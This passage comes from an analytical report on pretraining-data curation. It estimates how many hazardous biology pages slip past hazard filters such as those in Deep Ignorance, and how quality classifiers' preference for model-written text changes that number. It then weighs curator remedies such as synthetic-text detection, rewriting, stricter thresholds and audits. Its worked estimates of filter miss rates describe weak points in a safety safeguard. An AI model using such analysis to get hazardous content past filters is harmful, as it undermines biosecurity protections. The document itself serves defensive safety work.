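Having no hazard filter, as in Olmo 3's web pipeline, has a much larger effect than any of this. The miss rate is then 100%, so 230 hazardous pages in the example would reach the corpus, 30 of them because of the preference.

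### When the filters are not independent

The pages that a hazard filter misses are unlikely to be a random sample of hazardous pages. They could be clearer than the others or more muddled, and the quality classifier would treat them accordingly. If the miss rate and the pass rate vary from page to page, the expected number of pages of one kind that get through is

$$N = H\,\big(\bar{m}\,\bar{p} + \operatorname{Cov}(m, p)\big)$$

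The bars mark averages over the hazardous pages. Cov(*m*, *p*) is the covariance, which is positive if the pages the hazard filter is more likely to miss also tend to be more likely to pass the quality filter. The next table applies this to 1,000 hazardous pages, 400 of them clear explanations and 600 muddled. In both cases, the average miss rate is 5% and the average pass rate is 10%.

| | Pages | Quality pass rate | Miss rate, clear pages easier to catch | Pages that get through | Miss rate, clear pages harder to catch | Pages that get through |
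|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 19% | 2% | 1.5 | 8% | 6.1 |
| Muddled | 600 | 4% | 7% | 1.7 | 3% | 0.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 3.2 | 5% | 6.8 |

If the two filters were independent, 5 pages would get through. The true number could be a third lower or higher, depending on which pages the hazard filter tends to miss. That difference is larger than the 30% that the hypothetical preference adds to the model-written pages. Developers can't calculate the true number from the filters' average accuracy alone, even if they know it exactly.

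There is some evidence that the two filters select for related qualities. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu because in early experiments even their largest models did poorly on medical benchmarks after training on ordinary FineWeb. This suggests that an educational filter concentrates technical knowledge, and hazardous biology is close to medicine. Hazardous pages, whether written by people or models, therefore probably pass the quality filter at a higher rate than the 8% that FineWeb-Edu keeps overall.

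That raises the number of hazardous pages that get through, but the sign of the covariance depends on which pages the hazard filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues' filter seems to catch formal technical prose most readily. It was trained mainly on research papers and rewrites of them, and most of the documents it rejected in the final training phase came from a collection of papers. If clear technical pages are both easy to catch and likely to score well on quality, the covariance is negative and fewer pages get through than the simple calculation predicts. But nobody has looked at the quality scores of the missed pages.

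The use of related annotators could have the opposite effect. Llama 3.3 chose the hazard filter's listed terms and labelled about 30% of its classifier's training examples, and an earlier Llama model rated the pages for FineWeb-Edu. If both models tend to see a certain kind of page as a harmless lesson, the hazard filter would miss those pages and the quality filter would score them highly. This is a guess based on how the filters were made, and a developer could test it by having a different model, or biologists, label a sample of high-scoring pages.

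FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores only the opening of a page, while O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores every chunk. When the technical part of a long page comes late, the quality score depends on text that has little to do with the hazard, which should make the two filters' results closer to independent.

### Hazard classifiers and model-written prose

The worked example used the same miss rate for both kinds of page. In practice, a hazard classifier, like a quality classifier, could learn to treat model-written prose differently if language models wrote more of its positive examples than of its negative ones.

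O'Brien and colleagues' training set has this imbalance. Proxy knowledge could appear in forms other than research papers, so the team had Llama rewrite every proxy paper, and a sample of the general biology papers, as an article, a lecture and an exam. The table shows the number of the classifier's training documents from each source.

| Source of the training document | With proxy knowledge | Without | Share with proxy knowledge |
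|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled papers and reference texts | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Llama's rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

Language models wrote 68% of the positive examples and 14% of the negative ones, if the web pages count as human-written. The formula given earlier for classifiers that learn from examples then gives an authorship factor *A* of about 13. At the extreme, the classifier would assign a page in Llama's style 13 times the odds of being hazardous that it would assign an otherwise identical human page. The real effect must be much smaller, because a document's subject separates the positive and negative examples well, so the classifier doesn't need to rely much on style.

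This effect would work against the quality classifier's preference, and a fairly small difference in how often the hazard classifier misses model-written and human pages would be enough to cancel it. If the hazard filter missed 3.85% of model-written hazardous pages and 5% of human ones, the model-written pages in the worked example would drop from 50 to 38.5. A 13% pass rate would then leave 5 of them, the same number as the human ones. The effect could apply only to pages that the term list had flagged, because the others never reach the hazard classifier.

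The test set holds 2,444 proxy papers and 7,338 rewrites, so it could show whether there is such a tilt, but the published recall combines the two. The term list missed roughly 194 documents in total, so its miss rate is at most 2.6% for the rewrites and 7.9% for the papers. But these rewrites are close copies of papers, and the prompts for articles and lectures told Llama to keep every technical term. The miss rate may be different for explanations that a chatbot writes from scratch for a general reader.

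Chen and colleagues' experiment gives a reason not to assume that a hazard classifier works equally well on model-written and human-written text. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones by answering WMDP questions and ordinary science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful categories, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. But when they used Sonnet to check the pages that the small classifier had flagged, models trained on the filtered data had slightly more harmful knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data, although the test scores suggested that this second step would improve the filter.

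They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents. If so, accuracy on model-written text would be a poor guide to accuracy on the web, which in 2025 was still mostly human-written. A classifier tuned on the older web might also do worse as the web fills with chatbot prose, but no experiment has tested this.

One of the six methods might avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues measured each document's perplexity under an ordinary model and under a copy specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents whose perplexity was much lower under the copy. Both models should predict fluent model-written prose easily, so style should have little effect on the comparison. But Chen and colleagues finally chose the small fine-tuned classifier, and they did not compare any of the methods on human-written and model-written pages.

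### How much would the extra exposure matter?

*Deep Ignorance* contains enough figures for a rough estimate of how much proxy text gets through the filter. The term list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or 34.5 million, and Llama labelled 11% of these, or 3.9 million, as containing proxy knowledge. If the list also missed 2% of all such pages, as in the test on papers, about 80,000 stayed in the corpus. At the average length of a DCLM document, that is around 100 million tokens, a fiftieth of the proxy text the unfiltered model was trained on. The count of proxy pages is probably too high, because O'Brien and colleagues told Llama to answer yes in borderline cases, and the 2% may be too low.

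Suppose the corpus came from a recent crawl in which 24% of the hazardous pages were model-written, and the quality filter passed those pages at 1.3 times the rate for human-written ones. The text that the hazard filter misses would grow by about 7%, or 7 million tokens. If the term list missed 20% of the proxy pages instead of 2%, about 1.2 billion tokens would get through and the preference would add about 85 million. The preference adds the same fraction however much text the hazard filter misses.

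The proxy tests allow a guess at how much 7% more text would raise a model's score. The unfiltered model was trained on about 50 times as much proxy text as the filtered one (between five and six doublings) and scored about 12 points higher on the completion test. If each doubling added the same amount, about two points, 7% more text would add 0.2 points. The test has 1,076 questions, and its sampling error alone is more than a point, so it could not detect such a difference.

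The first pages that a model sees may affect it more than later ones, which would make this estimate too low. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With a perfect filter the models predicted Spanish very badly, but they improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. A language is easier to pick up from scattered examples than laboratory knowledge, so a few missed documents may teach a model less about hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford also worry that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses.

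Researchers have also tested filtering by trying to teach filtered models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the proxy papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Models trained on all the data and then given a safety treatment to suppress the knowledge soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. In a similar test by Shilov and colleagues, models with 254 million parameters trained without Wikipedia's biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, whereas a model trained on those articles and then put through unlearning needed 13 million.

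Seven million extra tokens scattered across pretraining look small next to these amounts. The comparison is loose, because the fine-tuning text was all relevant papers and came at the end of training, when a model learns new facts faster. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering. They expect that enough good data would eventually undo the filtering, and think the cost of obtaining such data is an attacker's main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

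The content of the extra pages may matter more than their number. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, reports an experiment on the most heavily filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. After fine-tuning the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from proxy papers, the researchers estimated how much each token had helped on the proxy test. Filtering the highest-scoring tokens raised the model's error on the test by 0.062, while filtering tokens at random raised it by 0.003. If a small part of the text provides most of the benefit, a few good explanations could outweigh thousands of vague ones. The preference for model-written explanations would then matter more if quality classifiers picked out those good ones, and less if the model-written pages mostly repeated basic material.

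Resistance also varies by field and method. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reverse the filtering relatively easily in models trained on protein sequences. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained models during pretraining to predict medical text badly. At a billion parameters, such a model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model that had only been filtered to match an unfiltered one. A few extra pages in the corpus would pose less risk to a developer who used this kind of suppression, though Glarou and Jaggi tested it against deliberate fine-tuning and not against pages that a filter had missed.

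These tests all measure what a model knows without help. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when both had it. A chatbot that can search the web can find a hazardous page that is still online, whether or not the page was in its training data.

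## What could curators change, and at what cost?

### The case for changing nothing

Curators could reasonably leave a preference for model-written text alone, since many of them now have language models rewrite web pages as questions and answers, textbook passages or summaries, then train on the result. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) describes one such method, DatologyAI's BeyondWeb, and reports results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens. A model trained only on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, averaged 56.6% on 14 benchmarks. Replacing 40% of the tokens with rewritten pages from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC raised the average to 61.1%, and replacing them with BeyondWeb's rewrites raised it to 63.7%.

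DatologyAI sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large gain. Its researchers also ran a smaller test that is more relevant to quality scores. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, half of them from good web pages, and varied the other half.

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6% |
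| Ordinary web pages, rewritten by a model | 48.6% |
| The same good pages again, rewritten by a model | 49.2% |

Rewriting good pages beat adding ordinary ones by 3.6 points, even though the rewrites repeated facts the model had already seen. Rewritten ordinary pages did nearly as well, so most of that gain came from the rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that rewriting raises a page's quality score, and this test suggests the higher score can reflect real training value.

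*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hugging Face, found that the gain from rewriting pretraining text depends on the kind of rewriting. The study trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of rewritten and original text, starting from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5. Models trained on the original pages alone averaged 11.8 across 12 benchmarks. Adding Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average to 13.1, but plain DCLM text did better, at 13.8. Only some formats clearly beat DCLM, such as worked mathematics problems (15.3) and tables (14.8). Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of these gains may come from matching the format of the benchmarks. They tested two of DatologyAI's simple baseline prompts, but not the full BeyondWeb recipe.

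These results support having curators rewrite pages more than they support favouring model-written pages already in the crawl. A curator who rewrites pages knows the source, the model and the prompt. Niklaus and colleagues also found that rewritten text worked better mixed with original web text than alone, which gives curators a reason unrelated to safety to keep human writing.

A high score can accurately reflect a page's training value and still work against hazard control. If a model learns more from a clear rewrite of an ordinary biology page, it will presumably learn more from a clear rewrite of a hazardous one. Rewriting also multiplies any hazardous text the filter missed. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens in which a small model turned FineWeb pages into mathematics problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials. They did not filter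 for or against any topic. If a hazardous page were rewritten in all four formats and the original stayed in the training data, its content would appear up to five times. By comparison, a preference for model-written text added at most 30% in the worked example above.

Curators who want to limit the preference have several options, and researchers have tested most of them only in part.

| Change | What researchers have tried | What is only proposed |
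|---|---|---|
| Detect and remove model-written text | Screening very small corpora | Screening a web crawl before quality scoring |
| Cut by crawl date | Corpora that happen to end before 2023 | Comparing cut-off dates, or cutting only some subjects |
| Use human ratings | Choosing annotator models with them | Checking annotators for a preference by authorship |
| Train on original and rewritten pairs | Nothing directly | The whole method |
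| Select within subjects | A full pretraining run | Measuring the effect on model-written text |
| Score groups of documents | Small models and purely synthetic text | Mixtures of human and model-written text |
| Run a slower hazard filter last | Hazard filtering of text already filtered for quality | A much larger hazard classifier, with stricter thresholds for some pages |

### Removing model-written text

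A curator could run a detector before the quality classifier and drop whatever it flags. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are model-written, and the detector has the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Pangram's open version on English text. It would remove about 173 model-written pages and 34 human ones, and the model-written share would fall from 24% to 8%. The human pages lost are few, but most of them could be the formal explanations that an educational corpus needs. A gentler rule would require a higher quality score from flagged pages, so that an excellent page flagged by mistake could still be kept. Nobody seems to have tried this.

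Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose judging shards (batches of documents) instead of pages, so that errors on single pages average out. They compute three statistics for each batch: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. With these in a vector *f*, the score is the distance from typical human text,

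$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

where *μ* is the average and *Σ* the covariance of the same statistics in text from before generative models were common. The covariance stops two statistics that rise and fall together from counting twice.

When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold from the same 15 documents they had used to estimate *μ* and *Σ*, the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical samples, against a target of 5%. When they set it from a separate 100 documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every domain. They had generated all the "human" text except the source code from templates, so these rates are weak evidence of how the method would treat real encyclopaedias or contracts. They did not test plain-language material or the work of non-native writers, but warn that the method might flag both.

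Their pruning experiment shows the harm in removing too much data. They hid eight invented facts among 37 mostly synthetic shards, pruned the shards, and fine-tuned a small model on what remained. The model learned the facts about equally well without pruning and with up to 60% of the shards removed. At 75%, pruning had deleted some of the facts, and recall fell.

Computing time is a further obstacle. On one processor core and without optimisation, the three language models took between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens, or at least 55 million core-hours for the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Myakala and colleagues treat the figure as an upper limit and had no GPU to test a faster setup. The method also works only if batches differ in their share of model-written text. Batches filled at random from a crawl would have similar shares, so a curator would have to group documents by website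 or date.

Curators could avoid relying on detectors by using only crawl snapshots from before ChatGPT's release. This would exclude almost all chatbot text without wrongly removing any human-written pages from that period. DCLM's pool comes from those years, and DCLM performed best among the unrewritten web corpora that Niklaus and colleagues compared. But most of their benchmarks also predate 2023, so they can't measure what a model loses by never reading about later events, software or research. No study seems to have trained otherwise identical models on data with early and late cut-offs.

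Two variants with smaller drawbacks are also untested. A curator could apply the date limit only to subjects near known hazards, where a model's lack of recent material may even be an advantage. Or the curator could change which copy of a page survives deduplication. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent page in each group of near-duplicates, so a version that a site owner had lightly edited with a chatbot could replace the human original. Keeping the oldest copy would avoid this without extra computation, but it would also discard genuine corrections.

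### Changing what the classifier learns

Much of a classifier's preference probably comes from its annotator, so curators might reduce it by training on human ratings instead. JQL, a filter for 35 European languages, comes closest to this, but it used human ratings only to select its model annotators. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate 511 English pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, three people to a page. Using these ratings and machine translations of the pages, they chose versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama, the three language models whose rankings came closest to the human ones. They then trained the classifier on these models' ratings of up to 500,000 pages in each language.

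In a pilot of the human study, some raters misunderstood the task despite written guidelines, so Ali and colleagues added a training session. In the main study, a majority of the three raters agreed on 78.5% of pages.

JQL does limit the effect of any single annotator's quirks. Ali and colleagues trained a separate scoring layer for each model and kept a page only if it ranked high enough under all three. In Nemotron-CC, by contrast, a high rating from one classifier is enough. Ali and colleagues used percentiles instead of a fixed score because Gemma's classifier scored pages higher than Mistral's, and Mistral's higher than Llama's. When they required pages to rank in the top 30% under each classifier, they kept 15.8% fewer tokens than the rule-based filter of FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual corpus, and models trained on the result scored 7.2% better on benchmarks at the end of training.

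This system would preserve any preference that all three models share. The three classifiers ranked pages very similarly, with correlations above 0.87, and all used the same frozen embedding model, a newer version of Arctic-Embed. The human ratings couldn't have revealed a shared preference for model-written pages, because nobody had marked which of the 511 pages were model-written. A judge can rank a mixed set of pages much as people do and still place the model-written ones slightly too high.

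Training directly on human ratings at FineWeb-Edu's scale would take more than 15,000 hours of rating, assuming two minutes a page and one rating for each of 460,000 pages. Checking an annotator for bias would take far less time. The curator would compare the gap between human and model ratings on human-written pages with the same gap on model-written pages. If the gap varies from page to page with a standard deviation of one point, about 770 pages of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference between the two average gaps to within 0.1 points. At one human rating per page, that is about 1,540 ratings, almost exactly the number Ali and colleagues collected.

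Another option is to keep the annotator and train the classifier on pairs, each consisting of a human page and a model's rewrite of it. No study seems to have done this for a quality classifier. For a linear classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, a curator could add a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\sum_x \big(w\cdot e(x) + b - y(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w\cdot\bar{\delta}\big)^2$$

Here *y(x)* is the annotator's rating, *δ̄* is the average change in embedding from original to rewrite, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. When *λ* is zero, this is ordinary training. When it is very large, rewriting no longer changes the score on average, although the scores of individual pages can still rise or fall. Requiring equal scores within every pair would be too strict, because rewriting changes each page's embedding in a slightly different direction and the classifier has fewer than 800 weights.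 Enough pairs would force all the weights to zero, and every page would get the same score.

Generating the pairs would take little compute. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues report for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 rewrites of a thousand tokens each would take about three hours on one H100. Several models should write them, because a single model tends to repeat its own patterns. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 began with the same word.

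The main drawback would be lower accuracy. If the direction *δ̄* also separates coherent human pages from muddled ones, the penalty would make it harder to tell a 2 from a 3, where FineWeb-Edu's classifier already makes most of its mistakes. Pages would also get no credit for any real improvement from rewriting, though a curator who wants that improvement can rewrite the selected pages afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from search models, where Huang and colleagues removed a similar direction and eliminated much of the source bias.

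### Changing how pages compete

Olmo 3 shows that selecting pages by quality within each subject is practical at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues used a fastText version of a slower topic classifier to label all 9.7 billion pages, then divided each of the 24 topics into 20 quality bands, giving 480 groups to sample from. Curators can therefore decide how much science or shopping a corpus should contain without leaving it to the quality score.

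An educational filter that ignores subject can shift the mix of subjects differently in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, labelled pages by topic, format and reader's education level as well as educational value. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering at an educational value of 3.5 raised the topic's share in Romanian and lowered it in English. Models that continued training on the filtered Romanian text beat models trained on a JQL selection of about the same size. The gain can't be credited to balancing subjects, because the filter used only educational value.

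Selecting pages within each subject doesn't remove a preference for model-written pages on the same subject, and in the worked example of shopping and school pages it raised their overall share. A curator could also rank pages within periods, so that a page from 2026 competes only with others from about the same time. With 24 topics and three periods, Olmo 3's pool would still have about 130 million pages per group on average. Ranking within periods would stop recent model-written pages from displacing older human-written ones, but the preference would still affect which recent pages are selected.

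Scoring whole groups of documents addresses a different weakness, which is that a page's value depends on what else is in the corpus. Ten paraphrases of one explanation may each deserve a high score, although the tenth adds little. Jiao and Xiong, in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, define the value of a group *G* by training a model with and without it and comparing the losses on a small reference set:

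$$I(G) = L_{\text{ref}}(\text{trained with } G) - L_{\text{ref}}(\text{trained without } G)$$

A negative value means the group helped. Joint values varied widely among groups built so that their pages had nearly the same average value when measured one at a time.

They then continued training a 400-million-parameter model on groups chosen by joint value. Its performance on three text-generation tasks improved by 16.9% from its starting point, compared with 6.3% when they chose groups by the average value of single pages. Most of the 16.9% gain came from SQuAD, a reading test, where accuracy rose from 7.5% to 16.2%. With groups twice as large, the jump on SQuAD disappeared, and the gains across the three tasks were about 9% for joint value and about 5% for average value.

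In a second experiment, Jiao and Xiong applied practical selection methods to pools of rewritten DCLM pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was among the single-document methods that failed to improve on the baseline, while methods that account for how documents relate to each other did improve on it. Every page in those pools was model-written, so the result concerns redundancy among rewrites and doesn't show whether methods of the second kind would favour human text over model-written text.

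Scoring groups exactly takes a lot of compute because each score needs its own training run. As a shortcut, Jiao and Xiong measure how strongly a sample of each group's pages pull the model in different directions, then run the full calculation only for the 20% of groups where the directions differ most. This recovered 74% of the full method's ability to find the best groups and used 27% of its memory. For hazards, a curator could reject groups that help the model answer a reference set of hazardous questions, but that remains a proposal.

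### Running a slower hazard filter last

If two filters each judge pages one at a time against fixed thresholds, their order does not affect which pages survive, since a page must pass both. The order does affect how much computation they need. Quality filtering like FineWeb-Edu's reduces 15 trillion tokens to about 1.2 trillion, so a hazard classifier that runs afterwards can use about twelve times as much computation per token as one that runs first, for the same total.

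By the estimate given earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model would need close to 600,000 H100 hours to read all of FineWeb at peak speed. Reading only the filtered part would take 48,000 hours, plus 6,000 for the quality classifier. Real systems run several times slower than their peak, but developers have already used similar amounts of compute on data. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that producing REWIRE, a dataset of web pages rewritten by a Llama model of the same size, took about 352,000 GPU hours. If a fifth of the filtered text concerned biology, chemistry or medicine (an invented share), the large model could read just that text in under 10,000 hours at peak speed.

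O'Brien and colleagues in effect worked in this order, because their web pages came from DCLM. On a smaller corpus, a curator could also drop their term list and run the classifier on every page. Nobody seems to have tried this with a much larger model, or compared the two orders at equal cost.

The hazard threshold could also depend on the quality score. Let *p* be the probability that a page is hazardous, *h* the harm of keeping it if it is, and *v* the value of keeping it if it isn't. Removing the page is the better choice when

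$$p > \frac{v}{v+h}$$

If O'Brien and colleagues' scores were true probabilities, their threshold of 0.0105 would mean that keeping a hazardous page is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Clarity alone doesn't justify a lower threshold, because it makes harmless pages more valuable as well as making hazardous pages more harmful. The better argument for strictness is that harmless explanations are often replaceable. A corpus of a trillion tokens holds many good accounts of how vaccines work, so losing some does little harm, whereas a clear hazardous explanation may be one of very few. Stricter thresholds therefore make most sense for high-scoring pages on technical subjects that the corpus already covers well. Where coverage is thin, removing whole pages would lose knowledge, and removing single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, might do less damage.

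Curators who rewrite pages have one more reason to put the careful hazard filter after quality selection but before rewriting, because rewriting would turn each hazardous page into several. A second check on the rewrites that takes little compute would catch hazardous detail the rewriting model added.

A small audit would show whether any of these changes are worth making. If O'Brien and colleagues' term list wrongly let through about 80,000 of the 375 million pages it passed, as estimated earlier, a random sample of 140,000 passed pages would contain about 30 misses, enough to estimate the total to within roughly a third. A 70-billion-parameter model could read the sample in about seven hours at peak speed. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, biologists would have about 1,400 pages to check, which would take about 50 hours at two minutes each. The model should come from a different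 family than the one that labelled the filter's training data, so that it doesn't repeat the same oversights. The curator could then check whether the model-written pages among the misses have higher quality scores than the others.
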